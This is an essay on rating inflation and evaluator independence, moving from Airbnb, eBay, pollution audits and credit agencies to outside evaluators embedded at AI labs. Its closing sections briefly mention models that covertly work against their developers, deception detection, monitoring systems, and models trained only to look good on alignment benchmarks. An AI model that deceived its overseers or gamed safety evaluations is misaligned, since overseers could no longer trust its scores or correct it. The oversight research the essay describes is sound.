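Airbnb's ratings look extremely high compared with TripAdvisor's hotel ratings, but much less so compared with TripAdvisor's ratings of holiday rentals, which are more like Airbnb's properties. Most of the difference between the sites therefore seems to come from what people are rating. Guests may be more satisfied with holiday rentals than with hotels, or they may rate an individual owner more kindly than a company.

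Zervas and colleagues also matched properties listed on both sites, using location and similar names and descriptions. These properties were still rated higher on Airbnb, where the share with at least 4.5 stars was 14% higher. A property's rating on one site was only weakly correlated with its rating on the other, which they take as a sign that the two sites' users have different tastes. But bunching could also produce a weak correlation, because if nearly every property has 4.5 or 5 stars, small differences in rounding and luck can hide real agreement about which ones are better.

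The share of Airbnb properties with at least 4.5 stars was 91% in 2018, slightly lower than in 2015. By then the ratings may have had little room left to inflate.

### Counting the silence on eBay

Ratings on eBay are even closer to the maximum. Filippas and colleagues cite economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found that the median seller had 100% positive ratings and that a seller with 98.21% was near the bottom tenth.

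Nosko and Tadelis treated missing ratings as information about a seller, because disappointed buyers often leave no rating. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, not just the rated ones. Suppose two sellers each make 1,000 sales. One receives 700 positive ratings and 5 negative ones, and the other receives 500 positive and 3 negative. Under the usual measure, the share of ratings that are positive, the first seller scores 99.3% and the second 99.4%. Dividing by all sales gives 70% and 50%, which separates the sellers clearly and reverses their order.

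They then tested the measure in an experiment on eBay's search results. For a randomly chosen group of buyers, the site gave more prominence to sellers who scored well on it. These buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. The result suggests that a marketplace can profit from telling good sellers from bad ones, since a buyer may blame the whole site for a bad experience and leave.

But eBay could get this benefit without showing anyone the new measure, by using it to decide which sellers buyers saw first.

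### Can 25 sales be enough?

*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about eBay. In its model, each seller is either high or low quality, and each sale gives the buyer a good or bad experience. Buyers are more likely to leave a rating when the experience has taught them something, and less willing to report a bad experience than a good one. After 25 sales, which produce about 17 ratings, the model identifies a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

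Hui and colleagues tested the model's assumptions on sellers who joined eBay in March 2011. As the model predicts, buyers rated a seller's early sales more often than later ones. The researchers also used negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and that were later removed. While such a rating was visible, the next buyers were more likely to leave a rating, and more likely to leave a negative one. eBay's data lacked some figures the model needed, so in 2022 the researchers asked American online shoppers to estimate them.

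This is consistent with the evidence that ratings bunch near the top. When almost every rating is positive, a few negative ones can be very informative if buyers know how to interpret them, as the model assumes they do.

The result also depends on there being only two types of seller. The shoppers thought that about 70% of new sellers were of high quality, so someone who called every seller good would be right 70% of the time. Telling good sellers apart takes far more ratings than the seventeen that can help a buyer avoid a bad one. If one seller satisfies 99% of customers and another 98%, and every customer leaves an honest rating, it takes about 1,100 ratings of each to show a difference at the usual 95% level.

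### What a site gains from generous ratings

A site that earns a commission on each sale wants buyers to buy now and to trust it enough to return. If it earns $5 from a sale, it gains by hiding a seller's faults only when the buyer's disappointment costs it less than $5 in future commissions. A terrible seller could easily cost it more than that, but an adequate one might not.

Decker (2022) argues in *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* that Airbnb has a reason to identify its worst properties but not its best. In December 2019, 71% of Airbnb's American listings displayed five stars. Suppose two guests are choosing between a hotel worth 4 to each of them and two Airbnb properties, one worth 6 and the other worth 3. With exact ratings, one guest books the better property and the other chooses the hotel, so they get an average value of 5. If both properties have five stars, the guests expect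 a value of 4.5 from either and prefer both to the hotel. Airbnb then gets two bookings instead of one, but the guests' average value falls to 4.5, even though they know that the top rating includes some mediocre properties.

Decker estimated the size of this effect for 56 American destinations in 2018 and 2019. Compared with ratings that fully revealed quality, the existing system:

- cost guests $288 million
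- raised Airbnb's profits by $18 million
- raised hosts' total profits by $103 million
- shifted almost $750 million from high-quality hosts to medium-quality ones

Guests therefore lost about $16 for every extra dollar that Airbnb earned. Most of their loss came from being unable to tell outstanding properties from average ones, and the rest came from hosts having less reason to improve.

These estimates assume that Airbnb's rating system maximises its profit. They show how much Airbnb would gain if it does, but not whether Airbnb designed the system for that purpose. Guests' kindness alone could produce the same bunching, though Airbnb would still have little financial reason to correct it.

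Decker points out that hotels on Booking.com have more widely spread ratings, and that travellers can also read about those hotels elsewhere. Most Airbnb properties are rated only on Airbnb. As with the paid certifiers in economic theory, a site has more power to hide differences when buyers have no other source of information. In the model, Airbnb still needs informative ratings at the bottom of the scale, because otherwise guests couldn't avoid the worst properties and the business would not survive.

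### Fandango rounds up

On Airbnb, it is hard to separate the site's influence from the guests'. Fandango, an American site that sells cinema tickets and also published film ratings, is a clearer case because it changed ratings after users had submitted them. HuffPost's *Fandango's Movie Ratings Are Full Of Crap, Says FiveThirtyEight* reports that in 2015 the news site FiveThirtyEight found Fandango often rounded a film's average up to the next half star instead of to the nearest one. Fandango also raised one film by a full star for no apparent reason. Practically no film had fewer than three stars out of five.

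Rounding can't explain all of that. If Fandango raised a film to three stars by at most half a star, its average was already at least 2.5. So most of the generosity came from users, and the site added to it.

Rounding up also inflates ratings more than it compresses them. A film averaging 4.1 would show 4.5 stars instead of 4, and one averaging 3.6 would show 4 instead of 3.5, so the better film would stay half a star ahead. Differences disappear mainly at the top of the scale, where films averaging 4.6 and 4.8 would both show 5 stars instead of 4.5 and 5. The main harm was that films looked better than their audiences had rated them, on a page that sold tickets.

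Fandango told FiveThirtyEight that the rounding was a software glitch and promised to fix it. The data analyst Olteanu notes that the site's rating system changed slightly soon after. Fandango's explanation may be true, and nobody has shown that it inflated ratings deliberately. But its staff had less reason to look for an error that helped to sell tickets than for one that lowered every rating.

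In 2016 Fandango bought Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects film reviews. Three years later, Rotten Tomatoes began to base its main audience score on ratings from people it had verified as ticket buyers. Adweek reports that the change was meant to stop "bad actors" from manipulating scores, and that Fandango denied its main purpose was to sell more tickets.

Checking that reviewers bought tickets makes it harder for people to attack a film they haven't seen. It may also raise scores, since people usually pay for films they expect to like. Rotten Tomatoes now gives a "Verified Hot" badge to films with a verified audience score of at least 90% and enough ratings (500 for a wide release). Readers who see only the badge can't tell a film that scored 90% from one that scored 98%.

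Outsiders need different evidence to detect each kind of inflation. They can detect a site's own changes by comparing the ratings it displays with the ratings users submitted, as FiveThirtyEight did. To detect inflation by the users themselves, they need a separate measure of satisfaction, such as private answers or written comments.

### What happened when sites tried to fix their ratings

Hiding each side's rating until both have submitted one has done little to lower ratings. Filippas and colleagues cite an experiment in which this change reduced the share of five-star ratings on Airbnb by only 1.5 percentage points. The labour site had hidden ratings this way from the start, and its ratings inflated anyway. These results make sense if raters are mainly being kind, since a bad score still harms the seller even when the rater is safe from retaliation.

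Changing the words on the scale appears to work better. Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari ran a randomised experiment on an online labour market, in which employers answered an extra question about the worker. Some employers saw an ordinary numerical scale, while others chose among descriptive phrases, most of them positive. Ratings were much less crowded at the top when the phrases gave each level a specific meaning. An employer who can choose between several degrees of praise can be kind to an adequate worker without calling them the best.

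This kind of experiment can't show whether the phrases would keep their meaning for years. If the new answers affected workers' chances of getting jobs, employers would have the same reason as before to choose the highest one. Filippas and colleagues expect raising the top of a scale or adding new categories to help only temporarily.

A site can also limit how many people receive the top grade. The US Army lets senior officers rate no more than half of their subordinates as "most qualified". Such a quota would be difficult to impose in a marketplace, because buyers rate sellers one at a time and most have no group to rank. The site can instead set a stricter standard itself.

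eBay did this in 2009, when it replaced its Powerseller badge with a Top Rated Seller badge that was harder to earn. Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Steven Tadelis compared categories of goods in which the new standard had reduced the number of badges by different amounts. More new sellers entered the categories where badges had become scarcer. The quality of these newcomers was also more varied, with more sellers at both the high and the low end.

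Both changes have a plausible explanation. When most established sellers have a badge, buyers distrust sellers without one, which discourages newcomers. When only the best sellers have it, lacking one counts less against a seller and earning one is worth more. The sellers who lose most are those just good enough for the old badge but not for the new one.

The reform suggests that a site paid by sellers doesn't always prefer to blur the differences between them. eBay took a valuable badge away from many of the sellers whose commissions it depended on. It could set the badge's new standard itself, but it can't make millions of buyers rate more strictly.

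### What carries over to arenas

People who vote in an arena don't have to worry about hurting a seller, because the models are unnamed and nobody loses a week's work over one vote. The format also prevents general inflation, because every win for one model is a loss for another. A voter who wants to be kind to both models can only declare a tie, which counts as half a win for each, so the average model still wins half of its battles. The close scores at the top of Arena's text leaderboard therefore need another explanation, such as models that are similar or questions that are too easy.

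Arena's newer agent scores are more exposed to changes in users' standards, because users in Agent Mode mark a task as a success or praise the work without comparing two answers. If people come to expect more, a model tested in November could receive less praise than an equally good one tested in June. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among models used during the same period, but not between periods. Approval rates could also bunch near the top. If users approve 97% of one model's tasks and 98% of another's, Arena would need about 3,700 sessions, divided equally between them, to show a difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

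Inflation by the site applies more directly to arenas, since an arena also decides how to turn people's votes into a published score. An outsider could check for inflation as FiveThirtyEight did, by recalculating the scores from the original votes, though Arena releases only some of its votes. Arena currently gives every model a separate rank, so its display doesn't group adequate and excellent models in one top grade.

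Airbnb earns money when a customer books a mediocre property, whereas Arena's testing fees don't depend on anyone choosing a particular model. Arena is more like eBay in that it too can profit from detailed data on quality without publishing a more precise ranking.

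## What happened when other industries changed who pays or picks the rater?

eBay made its badge harder to earn by its own choice. In other industries, courts, regulators and the raters themselves have changed who picks the rater or who pays, and economists have compared the ratings produced under each arrangement. Their studies of pollution audits, town budgets and bonds give better evidence about cause than the AI cases, where several things usually changed at once.

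### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

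These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

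The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
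4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants that had stayed on the old system. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges'. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they combine several of the study's estimates.

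| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, re-checks | New system, auditors | New system, re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Particles in smoke: just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported almost three-quarters of smoke readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Re-checks found many plants far above the limit and some far below it. Clean and dirty plants were thus getting nearly the same score, the kind of failure critics suspect in AI rankings. The cleanest plants lost credit too, perhaps because making up an ordinary passing reading was cheaper than documenting a very low one.

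The new system removed about 80% of the false passes. Assuming auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, about 34% of the passes were false under the old system and 8% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants on the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the experiment.

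Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. In the article itself, the fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

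The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so plants slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report.

### Why the package can't be taken apart

The experiment compared the whole package with the old system, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of the four changes would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few for reliable estimates.

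Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts to depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee and still invent their readings. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work, even with some re-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the measurements cost would still have a reason to skip them.

The accuracy bonus probably made auditors more honest. The pollution they reported at plants on the new system fell steadily in the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed roughly flat. But all the auditors on the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no random comparison. The researchers also showed auditors how their first-year readings would have scored, which might have made them more careful even without the money.

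The evidence that re-checks alone improve accuracy is weaker, and the researchers call it tentative. After the colleges re-measured an audit firm's readings at a plant on the old system, the firm tended to report more accurately at other plants on that system.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed an expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are more honest than auditors chosen and paid by the plants. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size wasn't. The old system was also a fair comparison for anyone interested in paid raters, because most audit markets work the same way. Duflo and colleagues said that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

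In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random and fixed their fees across the state. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator still had not introduced on-site re-checks four years later. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The success of the full package is therefore only partial evidence that Gujarat's version works.

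India's national environment audit rules of 2025 also require random assignment of auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

### A lottery for town auditors in Italy

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing the effect of assignment alone. Every municipality needs an auditor to check its budget, and until 2011 the mayor's majority on the council chose one. A law passed that August replaced this choice with a computerised draw from a list of qualified accountants. The auditors' duties and the rules on their pay stayed the same.

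Towns switched to the lottery between 2012 and 2015, as their auditors' three-year terms ended. The dates were unrelated to the towns' finances, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

The lottery broke many of the ties between auditors and mayors. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8%, and their spending on debt repayment rose by 9%. The towns achieved this by collecting more property tax, mostly from a wider tax base, without cutting spending. The gains were larger in towns where the old auditor had lived locally or finances had been poor.

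These figures measure how well towns managed their money, not how accurate the audits were. Italian auditors also advise towns on their budgets, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. Besides changing who picked the auditor, the lottery removed auditors' hope of a second term, and almost 14,000 newcomers joined the list, making up about 60% of it.

In small towns, most of the improvement came where the lottery assigned a newcomer. Large towns had to take auditors with previous municipal experience, and they improved too, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. In a later version of the study, the gains were larger when the auditor had more expertise. A lottery therefore needs to draw from a qualified pool, or the loss of expertise may offset the gain in independence.

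Mayors didn't all welcome the change. In 2019, large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

### S&P starts charging the companies it rates

Credit rating agencies made the opposite change, from charging the users of ratings to charging the companies being rated. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid the two main American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), for their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974.

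During the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different people. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's as a benchmark to separate the effect of S&P's new fees from changes in the bonds themselves. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, S&P's average rating rose from 7.0 to 7.5 after the switch while Moody's rose from 7.3 to 7.5. Moody's fees hadn't changed, so its 0.2-point rise would reflect something else, such as safer bonds. The comparison would attribute only the remaining 0.3 points of S&P's 0.5-point rise to its switch.

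When investors paid S&P for ratings, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying instead, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that gave S&P a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect larger fees or because the borrower was weaker. An unrelated change that made S&P more generous to all borrowers wouldn't have raised only those ratings.

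If weak borrowers' ratings rose while strong borrowers' ratings stayed the same, the gap between the two groups also narrowed. This is some of the best evidence that payment by the rated party can blur differences, but it shows that S&P became more generous, not that it became less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh on weak borrowers before 1974, in which case the new ratings could have been more accurate. To find out, researchers would need to check which set of ratings better predicted which borrowers later failed to pay.

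### A third agency enters

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn looked at defaults as well as ratings to see how S&P and Moody's responded to the growth of Fitch, a third agency that also charges issuers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study the effect of competition.

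Where Fitch grew, their ratings moved closer to the top grade and became a poorer guide to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also separated safe companies from risky ones less well. In one estimate, speculative-grade (riskier) companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade (safer) ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

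A third rating can matter a great deal to a bond issuer, as a change to the Lehman bond index in July 2005 shows. The index had used the lower of the S&P and Moody's ratings to decide whether a bond was investment grade, so a bond counted as speculative if the two agencies disagreed about which side of the boundary it was on. Lehman then added Fitch and began using the middle of the three ratings, which meant that Fitch's rating determined how the index classified those bonds.

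The main objection is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already getting worse for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tested several versions of this idea and found that Fitch's share wasn't related to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't harder to judge. As a further check, they predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market shares, so that later events in an industry couldn't influence the prediction.

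These checks didn't settle the dispute. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used the same measure of Fitch's market share but a different method to account for hidden differences between industries. They found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition from Fitch reduced the future profits that Moody's and S&P could earn from an honest reputation. But Moody's revenue grew by about 17% a year from 1997 to 2007, so Fitch hadn't made the business unprofitable. The explanation works only if Moody's and S&P expected to earn even more without Fitch.

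### A rival paid by investors

A competitor paid by investors might have a different effect. Egan-Jones, a small American rating agency, charged investors, while S&P charged issuers. In a 2014 paper, Han Xia compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. After that coverage began, S&P's ratings followed the companies' credit risk more closely, and changes in its ratings gave investors more new information. Xia attributes the improvement to S&P's concern for its reputation, since investors could now compare its ratings with those of an agency that issuers did not pay.

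However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it chose companies that investors were already worried about, S&P might have watched those companies more closely even without Egan-Jones's coverage.

An earlier comparison supports the idea that fees influenced S&P's ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Günter Strobl and Xia on companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that the fees caused the wider gap.

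Whether a rival improves or damages ratings doesn't depend only on whether investors or issuers pay it. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS did. DBRS itself appeared to be relatively lenient, so S&P and Moody's weren't simply copying it when they gave lower ratings.

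*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that ending payment by issuers would not be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency that no longer has a reason to flatter issuers may still have little reason to do careful work. The Gujarat researchers shared this concern, so they combined independent payment with re-checks and a bonus.

### The American plan to assign raters

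After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States considered a remedy much like Gujarat's. Senator Al Franken proposed that an independent body choose which agency first rated each structured finance product (a security built from a pool of mortgages or other loans), so that issuers could no longer shop for a generous rating.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to study the plan. The SEC then had to adopt the plan unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

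The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and, according to the law firm Orrick, considered three options. These were the assignment system, different ways of paying agencies for accuracy, and building on an existing rule that lets agencies see the data behind a product even when the issuer hasn't hired them, so that they can publish their own ratings. The staff didn't choose one. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes their call for more research before any decision.

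The SEC held a public discussion of the options in May 2013, but its 2014 final rules still let issuers choose their raters. The rules relied instead on disclosure and on keeping sales staff away from rating decisions. Americans for Financial Reform complained in *AFR Statement on SEC Final Rules Concerning Asset-Backed Securities* that the rating agencies' basic business incentives still encouraged inflated ratings.

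Nobody had tried assignment on credit ratings when the SEC rejected it. The staff had doubts about the plan, and the law allowed the SEC to look for an alternative. An assignment body could have used a lottery, but careless agencies would then have received as much work as careful ones. To reward accuracy, the body would have had to measure it, and a bond may take years to default. Gujarat's regulator didn't have this problem, because an engineer can re-measure a chimney within days.

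### Separating ratings from other business

The European Union has taken a less drastic approach to ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Since July 2026, its regulation has barred rating providers from selling consulting, audits or credit ratings through the same legal entity that issues their ESG ratings. Some other activities, such as producing financial benchmarks, can stay in that entity if the provider has safeguards against conflicts of interest.

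These rules address the risk that a provider will rate a company well to win its consulting business. They don't stop the company from choosing its rater or paying for the rating, and a separate subsidiary can still add to the same owner's profits. The rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

Some indirect evidence suggests that separating raters from the business side helps. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, who compared two teams at one credit rating agency. The team that monitored existing products judged their risk more accurately than the team that rated new ones and dealt more closely with the business side. The difference between the teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. But the two teams had different jobs, so business pressure may not be the only reason their judgments differed.

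### Which tools have the best evidence?

The table ranks five tools by how well these studies support them, from strongest to weakest.

| Tool | Strength of the evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Strong: part of a randomised trial, and tested nearly alone in Italy | Many qualified raters, and an assigner that the rated parties can't influence |
| Re-checking a random sample | Fairly strong: part of the same trial, with weaker evidence of a separate effect | A prompt, independent measurement, and a penalty or bonus |
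| Payment from a common pool | Moderate: tested only as part of the trial, though S&P's switch suggests that the payer matters | A fee that covers careful work, and a secure source of money |
| Competition | Mixed: studies of Fitch disagree, and Egan-Jones chose whom to cover | Users who can compare raters, and raters that don't all depend on the rated parties |
| Disclosure | Weak: no direct test of its effect on a rater's honesty | Readers who can understand the information and act on it |

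Assigning raters comes first because two studies in different countries support it. It would be harder to use where there are few raters. Italy had over 150,000 registered accountants who could work as auditors, while three agencies dominate corporate bond ratings. With so few agencies, each would soon be assigned the same issuers again, and could still gain from being known as lenient if issuers had any influence over the assignments.

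Re-checking ranks above common payment because the two separate pieces of evidence from Gujarat, on the bonus and on recent re-checks, both depend on someone measuring accuracy. Re-checking would suit AI benchmarks better than it suits bonds, since another evaluator can often repeat a test within days. It is harder to apply to an arena, where a second sample of voters may honestly prefer different answers.

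Paying raters from a common pool is still useful because it lets a regulator set a fee high enough for proper measurements. In Gujarat, the pool used money raised for the study. A permanent pool would need a regular source of money, such as a levy on every rated company, and a rule to stop the largest contributors from threatening to withdraw.

Disclosure ranks last partly because people can know about a conflict of interest and still be unable to act on it. In Gujarat, everyone involved knew the audits were unreliable, but the reports remained unreliable until the experiment changed the auditors' incentives.

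## Which arrangements keep AI evaluators independent of the labs they score?

In late 2026, AI evaluators protect their independence mainly by disclosing their conflicts and refusing labs' money. Labs usually still choose the evaluator, decide what it can see and remove confidential material from its reports. The most developed arrangements are for safety evaluations, which assess whether one company's models or practices are dangerous rather than rank products, though some of their terms would also suit a leaderboard.

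Five questions help compare these arrangements: who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who can block or delay its findings, who can re-check them, and whether it must show that its scores still separate strong systems from weak ones.

### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Dave and colleagues note that these conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal for conflicts of interest. An evaluator with poor access may miss a problem, and one paid more for a good result has a reason to overlook it.

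Arena would probably already comply with a ban on result-based pay, since it charges by the volume of testing. But a lab that spends $5 million a year on tests and can leave at any time has influence even if its contract doesn't tie pay to results. Such bans work best for single assignments, where the evaluator isn't hoping for repeat business.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of leading AI labs, took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from such labs and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Labs therefore can't use fees to pressure AVERI, but they can still decline the next audit.

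Carly Tryens, writing on AVERI's site, argues that existing rules call for secure audits but don't specify how to carry them out. She favours an enclave, a protected computing environment where auditors can study confidential data without taking it away. A leaderboard could use one to let outsiders study its full voting records.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a donor-funded nonprofit. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*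 (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

A report that METR published on 5 November shows how much a right to redact can remove. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

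Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to tell readers this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not give it the unredacted report because the report could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

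Readers lost much less information to the same kind of right to redact in an earlier exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the labs had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The damage from redaction therefore depends on the subject, and a lab's research speed is unusually sensitive. Redaction would work badly for a leaderboard, because readers need every score to know the ranking.

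*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff.

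These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Its work still has value, since METR told the public about the redactions and members of parliament acted on what it said. Anthropic could end the arrangement but would have to explain why, which protects METR only while the public is paying attention.

An independent evaluator can also lack a good way to measure its subject. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. If so, a safe model and an unsafe one could get the same score, even from an honest evaluator. Cotra wants labs to publish the evidence itself, so that more people can work out how to interpret it.

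METR reported how uncertain its measurement was. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest figure would mean almost no acceleration, so readers can see how much the finding depends on METR's choice of analysis.

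### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements that are narrower than that. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the agreements' terms.

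| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | It sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
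| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. But Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

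Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. This right would be easy to adapt to a leaderboard. An arena could publish any request from a lab to postpone a score, retire an old model or change a method, along with its answer. Readers could then learn about pressure on the evaluator that a list of its funders doesn't show.

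Critics say the assessors have too little access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

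Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale could influence an evaluator much more than a testing fee. OpenAI's protocols partly address this problem through conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But a low leaderboard rank creates no such danger, and delaying its publication would let the lab finish its launch before buyers saw the score.

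### Donors, members and taxpayers

Grants let evaluators refuse labs' money, but only as long as funders keep providing them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' association.

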